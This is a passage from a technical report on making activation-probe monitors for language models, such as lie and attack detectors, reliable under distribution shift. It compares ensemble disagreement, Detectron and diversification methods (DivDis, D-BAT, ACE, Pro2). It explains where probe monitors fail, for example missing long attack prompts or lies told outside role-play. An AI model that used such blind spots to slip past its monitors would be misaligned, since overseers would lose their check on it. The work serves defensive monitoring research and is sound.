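A weaker assumption is that disagreement and error change together, without being equal. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested it on hundreds of image classifiers. For each pair of classifiers they measured agreement on the source data and on the shifted data. On many datasets the points lie on a straight line once both rates have gone through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

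Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

When this happens, accuracy follows a line with almost the same slope a and intercept b. A developer can therefore fit a and b from unlabelled data and use them to estimate a classifier's target accuracy from its known source accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, for example, the agreement line has a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A classifier with 90% accuracy on clear images has Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, so the line gives 0.870 · 1.28 − 0.239 = 0.88, or 81% accuracy. The true accuracy line gives 80%.

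A refined version, which also uses each classifier's own agreement with the others, had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on the eight datasets where agreement was linear. Treating disagreement as the error rate was off by 2.6 to 9.0 points on the same datasets. A developer can check whether agreement is linear without labels. It was not linear on two datasets, one of tissue scans from different hospitals and one of wildlife photographs, and the estimates there were worse, with errors of about 5 points.

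An ensemble of linear probes could pass that check and still produce a wrong estimate. Baek and colleagues repeated the fog test with other kinds of classifier, including logistic regression. The accuracies of the linear models lay on the same line as those of the neural networks, but their agreement followed a line with a different slope and intercept. In several such cases agreement was still close to linear, so the check could miss the problem. Those linear models classified images rather than activations, so the size of the error for probes is unknown.

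A seed ensemble is also poorly suited to the method, because fitting a slope requires pairs with a range of agreement rates, and members trained with the same recipe tend to have nearly the same accuracy and agreement. Baek and colleagues used many architectures, or checkpoints saved during a single training run. A team with probes of several architectures could do the same, ideally with attention probes or probes with hidden layers, which are neural networks.

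### Why more members do not remove a shared error

Suppose that each member's score on an input has an error with variance s across inputs, and that the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the average of K members is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

(Ks + K(K − 1)rs)/K² = rs + (1 − r)s/K

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. With r = 0.9, a hundred members reduce the variance from s to 0.901s, or by 9.9%, which is the reduction that about 1.1 independent members would give. Adding more members can't reduce it by more than 10%.

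The spread between ensemble members doesn't measure the error they share. If each member's error is a common error plus one of its own, subtracting one member's output from another's cancels the common error. The spread therefore reflects only the individual errors, which have variance (1 − r)s, where s is the variance of each member's total error and r is the correlation between members' errors. At r = 0.9, the typical spread is √0.1, or about a third, of the typical error, so a developer who uses the spread as an error bar will underestimate the typical error by a factor of about three.

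The same correlation determines how well disagreement estimates error. For yes-or-no verdicts with an error rate e, two members disagree at the rate

d = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

where r is now the correlation between their mistakes. The table applies both formulas to probes that are wrong 10% of the time. It uses the same r for scores and verdicts, which in practice would differ somewhat.

| Correlation between errors | Disagreement between two probes | Variance removed by averaging 100 probes |
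|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 99% |
| 0.44 | 10% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Disagreement equals error only in the second row. The match that Jiang and colleagues observed therefore reflects how strongly the errors of certain networks correlate, and it may not hold for other tools. For the BERT copies, an error rate of 16% and a disagreement of 6.9% imply a correlation of at least 0.74. At that correlation, a hundred copies would remove only about a quarter of the variance.

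Probes in an ensemble can make correlated errors because they usually read the same activations from the same language model and are trained on the same examples, with the same labelling mistakes. Resampling the training data lowers the correlation a little, and new contrast prompts written by someone else would probably lower it more.

### Unanimous and wrong

In the two-coordinate example the correlation is exactly 1, because all converged logistic-regression probes are identical. They all give the lie outside role-play a score of −3.1, which corresponds to a 4% probability of lying, so the ensemble is confidently wrong. Its error and disagreement are both zero on the source data. On a target set of lies outside role-play, disagreement is still zero but the error is 100%.

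Real probes can also agree and be wrong. Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe for Llama-3.2-1B had an AUROC far below chance on HaluEval, and the score barely changed each time they retrained it. The retrained probes probably made the same mistakes, but AUROC can't prove this because it summarises rankings, not single verdicts.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) counted unanimous errors directly in a different kind of system, the language model Qwen3-8B. They sampled eight answers to each medical exam question. On MedQA, which is written in the style of medical licensing exams, all eight answers agreed on 59% of questions. Of those 746 unanimous answers, 100 (13.4%) were wrong. The error rate among unanimous answers was 17.7% and 22.3% on two other question sets, and 79.0% on MedXpertQA, a much harder set on which the model did little better than guessing.

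These members were repeated samples from one language model with fixed weights, so they had more in common than separately trained probes do. The percentages therefore do not predict how often a unanimous set of probes is wrong, but they show that this rate can change greatly with input difficulty while the vote looks the same.

Agreement still had some value in that experiment. When the eight answers differed, the system retrieved documents and asked again until all eight matched or eight rounds had passed. The error rate was 13.4% for questions settled in the first round and 58.2% for those settled in the fourth. The share of matching answers in the first round separated right final answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.677. The share in the last round had an AUROC of 0.512, close to chance, because the system had kept going until the answers agreed. A developer can make agreement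 less informative in a probe ensemble in the same way, since a stronger penalty or longer training may bring the members together without making any of them more accurate.

To separate right unanimous answers from wrong ones, Wang, Wang and Yang retrieved documents that supported other answers and asked the model eight more times with those documents. The majority moved away from the original answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong cases, depending on the dataset, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones, so most wrong answers survived. On MedQA, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 votes on its own, and irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones, so the content of the documents mattered.

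A developer can check an ensemble's unanimous verdicts by sending a small random sample of them to a person or a stronger model. If 300 such checks find no error, the error rate among unanimous verdicts is below 1% with 95% confidence. For a monitor, this mostly bounds the rate of false alarms and errors on ordinary traffic. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, 300 random inputs will almost never include one, so a probe that misses every attack would pass. The developer therefore also needs to test the probes on known attacks written in styles that the training data did not cover.

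### Training classifiers to disagree

An ordinary ensemble shows whether retrained probes happen to disagree. A more demanding test checks whether a probe could disagree with the deployed one and still fit the training data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, a test based on this idea. It gives one answer for a whole batch of unlabelled deployment inputs.

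The test starts from the deployed classifier f, its labelled training data P and a batch Q of new inputs. It trains a second classifier g, starting from a copy of f where possible, to do two things: predict the correct labels on P and contradict f on Q. With two classes, contradicting f just means learning the opposite of f's verdict. The loss is

Σ over P of ℓ(g(x), y) + λ · Σ over Q of ℓ(g(x), opposite of f(x))

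where ℓ is the usual classification loss, apart from a constant factor. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ to 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the number of inputs in the batch. Contradicting f on the entire batch is then worth slightly less than getting one more training example right, so fitting P always comes first. As a further safeguard, training stops if accuracy on held-out source data falls by more than 5 points.

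One such classifier may not find every possible disagreement, so the test removes the inputs on which g contradicted f and trains another classifier on the rest, up to five classifiers in total. The test statistic φ is the share of the batch on which at least one of these classifiers contradicted f.

In the two-coordinate example, f points along (1, 3) and passes every lie outside role-play. The probe (1, 0) fits the training data equally well and flags them all, so φ is 100% on a batch of such lies. On a batch of new source examples, every probe that fits P gives the same verdicts as f, and φ is 0. Deliberate disagreement thus exposes a failure that a hundred seeds would miss. (The same kind of training can also build candidates for a developer to choose from.)

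Real classifiers can memorise a few inputs, so φ will be above zero even when the data hasn't shifted. With long enough training, φ approaches 100% on any batch. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore run the procedure 100 times on batches of the same size drawn from held-out source data. The values of φ from these runs form the null distribution, which shows how much disagreement to expect without a shift. The test raises an alarm if φ on the deployment batch exceeds 95% of these values, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% for unshifted data. A developer can complete the 100 runs before deployment.

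A second version averages the predictions of f and the new classifiers and uses the entropy of that average in place of φ. It compares the distribution of this entropy over the batch with its distribution over source data.

Ginsberg and colleagues tried the test on three shifts that were known to hurt classifier performance. Accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on CIFAR-10.1, a later recreation of the dataset. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue scans, accuracy fell from 93% to 81% at a new hospital. The AUROC of a heart disease predictor fell from 0.88 to 0.70 on patients from other places. The table gives the share of 100 batches in which each test detected the shift.

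| Shift | Batch size | Ordinary ensemble (disagreement) | Detectron (disagreement) | Detectron (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 23% | 37% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 40% | 54% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 10% | 97% | 97% |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 13% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 2% | 24% | 45% |
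| Heart disease | 20 | 0% | 57% | 88% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 32% | 82% | 100% |

When tissue scans came from a new hospital, disagreement in an ordinary ensemble detected the change in only 13% of batches of 50, although the error rate had almost tripled. Classifiers trained to disagree detected it nearly every time with batches of ten. The heart disease comparison is harder to interpret because the ordinary ensemble used small neural networks and Detectron used decision trees.

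### A possible disagreement is not an error

Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if several classifiers that do well on the source data disagree more on the new data than on the old. This is a definition of underspecification, so the test can raise an alarm even when the deployed classifier is right.

Suppose the example has a third coordinate that is always 0 in the training data and 5 in an unfamiliar language. The deployed probe gives it no weight and correctly flags a lie in role-play in that language, at (1, 3, 5). The probe (1, 3, −3) fits the training data equally well but scores the same input at 1 + 9 − 15 = −5, so the test counts a disagreement. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) makes this objection to Detectron with a similar picture, in which the data move away from the boundary of a perfect classifier. The paper also reports that Detectron is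 good at detecting harmful shifts. Every shift in the table's experiments was harmful, so they don't show how often Detectron gives false alarms on harmless ones.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives conditions under which disagreement is equivalent to a real rise in error. One condition is that the correct label for a given input stays the same between training and deployment. For probes, this means the same activation must always have the same correct label. Stacey and colleagues' results on answer correctness suggest that this condition sometimes fails.

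A disagreement test can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a shift. If the family of classifiers is too simple to represent the true rule, every member that fits the source data may make the same error on the new data, in which case training for disagreement won't detect the shift. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with straight-line boundaries on data that need a curved one. If the family is too flexible, though, some member will disagree about almost any new input.

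### What the test would take for probes

It is unclear whether anyone has run Detectron on activation probes. Ginsberg and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and a model that makes predictions from patient records. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) later introduced an improved disagreement loss that helps on heart disease data with five severity levels. For two classes, the new loss is mathematically identical to the old one, so it doesn't help with binary probes.

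This takes little computation. A hundred calibration runs and one real run, with up to five classifiers each, require at most 505 probes, all of which can be trained on saved activations.

A more serious problem is that linear probes are too flexible in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels on 4,097 points in general position. With 4,000 training examples and a batch of 50, a probe could therefore fit every training label and contradict the deployed probe on the whole batch, whether or not anything had shifted. The values of φ would all be near 100%, so the test would detect nothing. Early stopping, a penalty on large weights or more training examples would help. Compressing the activations to a few dozen principal components would also help, but components chosen on source data may leave out the direction in which the new inputs differ.

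The stopping rule also needs to change when positives are rare. If 1% of the source data are attacks, a probe that labels everything harmless is 99% accurate, so a rule that allows a 5-point fall in accuracy would let the new probes stop detecting attacks altogether. AUROC, or a weighted error like the one in the Gemini study, would be a safer measure.

A batch test is also poor at finding rare attacks. If one input in 1,000 is a lie outside role-play, a random batch of 50 has only a 5% chance of containing one. The test suits broader changes, such as a new product, a new language or a sudden rise in long prompts. A team that runs it every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the inputs don't shift.

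The Gemini study would make a good first test case, because the plain linear probe there caught most short attack prompts but almost no long ones. A team could draw batches of 50 from each of three sets: new short prompts, long attack prompts that the probe misses, and long harmless prompts that it classifies correctly. The test should raise an alarm on about 5% of the short-prompt batches and nearly all of the attack batches. If it raises as many alarms on the long harmless batches as on the attack batches, it is detecting prompt length, which a developer could measure without training any probes.

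## How are probes trained to differ on purpose?

To have a real choice, a developer needs probes that all fit the training data but classify target inputs differently. Changing the seed may never produce such probes, since converged logistic-regression probes are all the same. Detectron trains classifiers to disagree with a deployed one, but only to test whether a batch of inputs has shifted. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE use a similar idea to build classifiers for deployment. They train several classifiers and reward them for disagreeing on unlabelled target data. Pro2 finds different directions using only the source data.

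### The common recipe

The developer runs the language model once on labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts, and saves the activations. The next step is to train several probes on the saved copy. (The literature calls them heads, because DivDis attaches them to one shared network.) Together they minimise

total loss = Σ (source loss of each head) + α · (diversity loss)

The source loss is the usual classification loss on labelled examples. The diversity loss, weighted by α, depends only on the heads' outputs on target inputs, so it needs no labels. Each training step draws one batch of source examples and one of target inputs, computes both losses and updates the weights.

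The target data must include inputs on which the competing concepts give different answers, because no other inputs can separate them. In the two-coordinate example, lying and role-play agree on the lie in role-play at (1, 3) and the honest text outside role-play at (−1, −3), but disagree on the lie outside role-play at (1, −3) and the honest role-play at (−1, 3). *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls the share of target inputs on which the concepts disagree the mix rate. The three methods make different assumptions about the mix rate.

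### DivDis: independent heads

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis. They decided against simply rewarding disagreement, because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every input while relying on the same features. DivDis instead makes the heads' verdicts statistically independent, by minimising their mutual information:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

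Here a and b are the verdicts of two heads, and the sum runs over the four combinations. To estimate p(a, b), DivDis multiplies the two heads' probabilities on each target input and averages over the batch. The result is zero when one head's verdict gives no information about the other's. (The mutual information used earlier as a disagreement score is a different quantity, calculated for one input at a time.)

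A head could also bring the first term to zero by labelling every target input positive. DivDis therefore adds a second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each head's average prediction on the target data and a chosen label balance. The developer sets this balance, usually to match the source data. Lee and colleagues gave both terms a weight of 10 in several of their experiments.

The first test of the method used points in a plane. The source points filled two opposite quadrants, so a vertical and a horizontal boundary separated the classes equally well, and the target points filled all four. Two heads learned similar boundaries for about the first 100 steps, then diverged until one relied on the horizontal coordinate and the other on the vertical. With 20 linear heads, the boundaries covered the whole range that fits the source data.

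A harder test used Waterbirds-CC, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its training set contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label perfectly. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a classifier handles worst. It was 7.0% for an ordinarily trained network and 82.4% for the better DivDis head. An ordinary ensemble of two reached 36.0% when Lee and colleagues chose its better member in the same way, so most of the improvement came from training the heads to differ.

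### D-BAT: one head against another

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the classifiers one at a time. The first, with probability p₁ of a positive label, learns from the source data in the ordinary way and then stays fixed. The second, with probability p₂, learns to fit the source data while minimising this agreement loss, averaged over target inputs:

A = −log [ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ]

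The expression in brackets is the probability that the two classifiers disagree if each one's label is sampled from its predicted probabilities. If the first classifier gives an input probability 1 of being positive, the loss reduces to −log(1 − p₂), which is the ordinary loss for training the second classifier on the label "negative". A third classifier would learn to disagree with both of the first two.

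Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both classifiers at once, but found that this tended to produce more complicated boundaries and could lose the ordinary solution. That solution is worth keeping because nobody knows in advance whether the simplest classifier is wrong.

In the two-coordinate example, the ordinary probe points along (1, 3) and misses lies told outside role-play. Suppose this probe assigns every input a probability of 0 or 1, α is 1, and the target set contains only inputs on which lying and role-play disagree. The source data then push the second probe to score (1, 3) as positive, and the agreement loss pushes it equally hard to score (1, −3) as positive. The role-play coordinate cancels out, so the second probe points exactly along (1, 0), the intended direction. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a similar result for two binary features, with the same restriction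 on the target set.

Most target sets also contain inputs on which the concepts agree, and the loss pushes the second probe to get these wrong. In the example, those inputs coincide with the training points, so the two losses conflict. The combined loss is lowest when the second probe gives the correct label on the training points a probability of 1/(1 + α(1 − r)), where r is the mix rate. With α = 1, that probability is 67% at r = 0.5 and 53% at r = 0.1, which makes the probe nearly useless on familiar data. With α = 0.01, it is 99% at r = 0.1.

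So α has to be chosen carefully. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to 0.000001, generally smaller for larger networks and for target data close to the training data. They used the smallest value for one of their best results, on the Camelyon17 tissue scans, where accuracy at a new hospital rose from 80.3% to 93.1%. At that weight, a target input pulls on the second classifier's output at most a millionth as hard as a badly misclassified training example does, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from disagreement.

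The same experiment suggests that the unlabelled data need not come from the exact place where the classifier will be used. Accuracy was still 88.8% when the unlabelled scans came from a different hospital than the test scans.

### ACE: confident disagreement on a few inputs

Daniels and colleagues require disagreement only where the heads already disagree most. The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, say 0.1. For two heads, each training step then works as follows:

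1. Every target input in the batch gets a score p₁(1 − p₂), the probability that head 1 calls it positive and head 2 negative, and a second score (1 − p₁)p₂ for the reverse.
2. ACE takes the k inputs with the highest first score and the k with the highest second score. In a batch of N inputs, k is half the lower bound times N, rounded down.
3. It treats those verdicts as if they were correct labels. On the first group, head 1 trains towards positive and head 2 towards negative, with a loss of −log p₁ − log(1 − p₂). On the second group the labels are the other way round.

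The target loss ignores all other inputs in the batch, so it doesn't force the heads to disagree on inputs where the concepts agree. Because the labels are hard (0 or 1), training also pushes each head's boundary away from the selected inputs, towards regions with few data points, where Daniels and colleagues expect the boundaries of human concepts to lie. The bound rises linearly from 0 to its final value during training.

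Two groups of equal size suit balanced data. If lies outside role-play are much more common than honest role-play, the developer can pool the scores and take the highest, regardless of group. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of heads, since K heads can disagree in 2^K − 2 ways, or 30 ways for five heads.

Training linear probes with ACE or DivDis can fail because two heads with identical weights receive identical updates under either loss, so they never separate. Developers will start from this position if they fit each head to convergence with penalised logistic regression before adding the diversity loss. The heads need different initial weights, and the diversity loss has to begin before they converge. D-BAT avoids the problem because its first head is fixed.

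### The same pair under each loss

In the two-coordinate example, the correct pair of heads is (1, 0) for lying and (0, 1) for role-play. The table gives their diversity loss when each head assigns 99.9% probability to its own verdict and both concepts are positive half the time. The columns have different units, so each value is best compared with zero, the lowest possible value.

| Mix rate | DivDis (mutual information, bits) | D-BAT | ACE, lower bound 0.1 | ACE, lower bound 0.5 |
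|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a mix rate of 0.5, lying and role-play are independent, so the correct pair of heads has no mutual information. At 0.1, the two concepts agree on 90% of inputs and share about 0.53 bits of mutual information, so DivDis penalises the correct pair. D-BAT's loss reaches zero only when the concepts disagree on every target input. ACE's loss stays at zero as long as the true mix rate is at least as high as the bound. If the bound is too high, ACE forces disagreement on inputs where both heads are right. With a bound of 0.5 and a true mix rate of 0.1, this happens on 80% of the inputs it selects.

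Daniels and colleagues prove these conditions in general. For DivDis, the ideal mix rate is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), where p and q are the shares of target inputs that are positive under each concept. It equals 0.5 when both shares are one half. If 1% of target texts are lies and 10% are role-play, it falls to about 0.11.

Pagliardini and colleagues objected early on that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, because it is highest for two classifiers that always give opposite verdicts. In their version of Lee and colleagues' toy task, minimising it gave a diagonal boundary instead of the correct vertical one. But their target points came only from the two quadrants where the concepts disagree (a mix rate of 1). Lee and colleagues used all four quadrants (a mix rate of 0.5), where mutual information works. The right loss therefore depends on how often the concepts disagree in the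 target data.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, reached the same conclusion two years before ACE. They trained classifiers on pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and varied the mix rate of the unlabelled pictures. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 points, and tuning α or adding heads did not recover the lost accuracy.

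### ACE's tests on images and text

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets in which two concepts match perfectly in the source data. Three are artificial: points on a grid, digits joined to photographs of clothing, and digits joined to photographs of vehicles. The others are Waterbirds-CC, celebrity photographs in which hair colour matches gender, and sentence pairs in which contradictions always contain a negation word. For each of the six datasets, they built target sets with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and trained every method with three seeds. They also ran ACE and DivDis on a safety task, detecting tampered measurements.

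The results mostly follow the theory. At a mix rate of 0.1, ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, ACE beat the other methods at mix rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. So a bound that is too low is safe in theory but lowers accuracy in practice, perhaps because the heads learn from only a small part of the useful target data.

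These comparisons use test labels to match each head to a concept, so they measure whether good heads exist, not whether a developer would find them. The tuning may also have favoured ACE. Daniels and colleagues chose each method's α without target labels, using the total loss on held-out source and target data. This loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE, but less reliably for the other two methods when the mix rate did not suit them.

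They also tested the original Waterbirds data, where the background matches the bird in about 95% of training photographs instead of all of them.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% ± 2.9 | 63.1% ± 2.9 | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9% ± 1.3 | 74.0% ± 3.6 | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.7% ± 1.1 | 70.9% ± 2.3 |
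| DivDis | 91.0% ± 3.2 | 72.9% ± 1.3 | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% ± 19.4 | 68.7% ± 1.5 | 33.1% ± 23.4 |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 and DivDis perform too similarly to say which is better for a developer who wants only a bird classifier. But ACE's other head recovers the background much more accurately than DivDis's, which matters when nobody knows in advance which concept is the right one.

D-BAT's result may be misleading. Pagliardini and colleagues reported an accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds, using an α of 0.0001 that they had tuned with target labels. Daniels and colleagues used a weight of 0.15, 1,500 times as large. In the two-coordinate example, too high a weight quickly ruins the second classifier, so the larger weight may explain much of the difference between their results.

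D-BAT recovered to 89.6% when the two heads had separate labels in the source data, one for the bird and one for the background. A probe developer could copy this by having a language model label the source texts for a known rival concept such as role-play. This helps only if some source texts contain one concept without the other, because otherwise both sets of labels are the same.

### Estimating the mix rate

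A developer with no labelled target data does not know the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues propose running ACE with a range of lower bounds and comparing the loss on held-out data. The loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, and then rise. The developer picks the highest bound before the rise. In the two-coordinate example with a mix rate of 0.1, the correct pair's loss is zero up to a bound of 0.1 and 6.9 at 0.2, so the rise would be easy to see.

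The signal was very strong on the artificial image datasets and moderate on the more realistic ones. To turn it into a rule, Daniels and colleagues chose the highest bound whose estimated loss was in the lowest 20%. They admit that this threshold was ad hoc and that they set it knowing the true mix rates and the test results. There is little evidence that the rule works until someone tests it on new datasets with a threshold fixed in advance.

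The procedure also takes many training runs, which require a lot of compute for image networks but little for probes on saved activations. A developer training such probes could try 20 bounds with several seeds each.

### Heads that differ on irrelevant features

A loss of zero for the correct pair is useful only if wrong pairs have a higher loss, as they do in two dimensions. At a mix rate of 0.1, confident linear heads without a bias can form only one other kind of pair, two heads with identical verdicts, and their mutual information is a full bit. DivDis would therefore still rank the correct pair first, even though that pair has 0.53 bits of mutual information.

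This changes if the activations have a third coordinate, which is 0 for English, +5 for French and −5 for German. Suppose the training texts are all in English and the target texts are all in French or German. The probe (1, 3, 5) fits both training points, scoring them at +10 and −10. On target texts, the first two coordinates contribute at most 10 in either direction, while the third adds 25 for French and subtracts 25 for German. The probe therefore flags every French text and no German text.

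Training could also pair this accidental language detector with the role-play probe (0, 1, 0). If half the texts of each kind are French, the two heads are independent whatever the mix rate, so their mutual information is zero. At a mix rate of 0.1, this pair therefore has a lower loss than the correct pair under DivDis. Its loss is also lower under D-BAT, at 3.1 against 5.6. Under ACE with a bound of 0.1, both pairs have a loss of about zero, and which one training finds depends on the initial weights. The developer may end up with a role-play detector and a language detector, and then can't select a lie detector because neither head is one.

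The example also undermines the estimate of the mix rate. These two heads disagree on half the target texts, so ACE's loss would stay near zero up to a bound of 0.5, even though lying and role-play disagree on only a tenth of them. The procedure measures how often the heads can disagree, which may be much more often than the concepts do.

Daniels and colleagues accept this as one of two fundamental limitations of ACE, the other being its sensitivity to the lower bound. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a related problem with D-BAT, which fails when distinguishing source data from target data is easier than learning a second useful feature. This could easily happen with monitors. If the labelled prompts are short and the unlabelled ones long, as in the Gemini study, two heads could satisfy any of the three losses by treating programming languages differently.

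The main remedy Daniels and colleagues suggest, borrowed from domain adaptation, is an extra term that would penalise differences between the representations of source and target data. Heads then could not exploit a feature that appears only in the target data. They also mention penalising the distance between examples of the same class, but they tested neither idea.

A strong penalty of the first kind could remove too much. In the example, it would suppress the third coordinate, which varies in the target data but not in the source data. But the training points all lie along (1, 3, 0), so the direction (3, −1, 0) also varies only in the target data. Suppressing both would leave only the direction (1, 3, 0), which gives the probe that misses every lie outside role-play. A developer who knows that language is irrelevant can safely remove just the language direction, but a general penalty doesn't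 incorporate that knowledge.

### Orthogonal directions from source data alone

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, use no unlabelled target data. Their method, Pro2, was designed for frozen embeddings from a pre-trained network, so it applies to activations more directly than the other methods do. It trains one linear direction on the labelled source data, then a second that predicts the labels as well as possible while being orthogonal to the first, and so on up to d directions, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. After each gradient step, it uses a QR decomposition to make the directions orthogonal again.

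Pro2 then uses a small labelled target set to fit a new classifier on the d resulting scores, so it combines its directions instead of choosing one. In the two-coordinate example, the first direction is (1, 3)/√10 and the second can only be (3, −1)/√10. Neither is the intended probe, (1, 0), but 0.32 times the first plus 0.95 times the second gives it.

Increasing the number of directions, d, reduces the error from leaving out useful ones but increases the error from fitting the final classifier, which grows roughly as √(d/M) with M labelled target examples. With 16 labels, √(d/M) is 0.5 for 4 directions and 16 for all 4,096 dimensions of a typical activation. Chen and colleagues recommend few directions, even just one, for small shifts and more for large ones. They report gains of 5% to 15% over ordinary linear probing on four datasets when target labels were scarce.

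Pro2 does not depend on a mix rate, and irrelevant features of the target data cannot affect the directions it learns. Its weakness is that probes with orthogonal directions can still make the same predictions. For example, if two coordinates of an activation are always equal, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal but agree on every input. Language models may well encode a concept redundantly in this way.

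Conversely, if the directions for lying and role-play are not orthogonal, the second direction can capture only the part of the lying direction that is orthogonal to the first. In the example, the second direction also scores both training points at zero, so the source data don't favor it over any other orthogonal direction. With thousands of dimensions, Pro2 would be unlikely to find it among its first few directions.

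Results from a related method support using target data where they exist. An earlier technique by Teney and colleagues penalises overlap between the classifiers' gradients, which for linear probes are the weight vectors. In Lee and colleagues' implementation, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4% on Waterbirds-CC, no better than an ordinary ensemble and far below DivDis's 82.4%. However, Chen and colleagues found that Pro2 beat the same technique in their own tests, so the comparison is weaker evidence about Pro2.

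### What changes with thousands of dimensions

The DivDis, D-BAT and ACE experiments above trained whole networks on images or text. Training linear heads on saved activations is easier in some ways, because the source loss is convex and memory is seldom a constraint. With linear heads, DivDis can estimate mutual information over the whole target set instead of a small batch, which answers a practical objection to DivDis from Pagliardini and colleagues.

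Heads can differ in too many ways, for the same reason that linear probes are too flexible for Detectron. In 4,096 dimensions, two heads could fit 2,000 source examples perfectly and still split 2,000 target inputs in almost any way that the diversity loss rewards, including at random.

Benoit and colleagues show that, in principle, a diverse set of classifiers may not include a single accurate one. If classifiers can produce any labelling of n target inputs, there is always a set of 2n − 1 of them that fit the training data, agree with each other on at most half of the target inputs, and do no better than chance on those inputs. For example, if there are two target inputs and both are positive, the three classifiers could answer (positive, negative), (negative, positive) and (negative, negative). Every pair differs on at least one input, and none of the three gets more than one right.

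The outcome depends on which solutions the learning method tends to find, because real training does not pick labellings at random. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best pre-trained network with the second-best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The best network differed between the two datasets, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would do. The choice of layer probably matters in a similar way for probes, so a developer should train candidates on several layers instead of relying on the one with the highest source accuracy.

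More unlabelled data is the simplest protection against random splits, since a linear head cannot memorise 50,000 target inputs. A weight penalty or compression to principal components would also help, as it would with Detectron. Calculating the components from source and target activations together makes them less likely to leave out the direction in which new inputs differ.

None of this stops the heads from using real but irrelevant features such as topic, length or language, and more data makes these features easier to learn. The developer can distinguish this problem from memorisation by testing the heads on fresh target inputs. If the heads disagree much less, or less confidently, than they did on the target inputs used in training, they have probably memorised the training inputs. If their disagreement closely follows prompt length or language, they are using an irrelevant feature,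 and the developer can remove that feature's direction or balance the target set before training again.

Rare positives cause a separate problem for monitors. Suppose one target input in 1,000 is an attack on which the concepts disagree. With a lower bound of 0.001 and a batch of 64, ACE's k rounds down to zero and the heads never learn to differ. Even one input per group would take a batch of 2,000. DivDis has the opposite problem if the developer copies the label balance from a source set that is half attacks, because the balance term then pushes every head to flag half of ordinary traffic. Developers can enrich the unlabelled set with suspicious inputs, such as those that an existing low-compute monitor scores highest. This likely makes the set's mix rate much higher than that of raw traffic.

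Two heads may be too few for so many possible rival features, but the evidence on adding more is mixed. Lee and colleagues tested low-resolution pictures made of four smaller images that all predicted the label, and four heads recovered every feature better than two. The largest gain was on street-view house numbers, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.1%. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from three, four or five heads on datasets with one main rival feature, and DivDis got worse as the number of heads approached 64. The number of heads should therefore roughly match the number of rival concepts a developer can plausibly name, and each additional head somewhat increases the number of labels needed for the final choice.

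## How is one candidate chosen with only a few labels?

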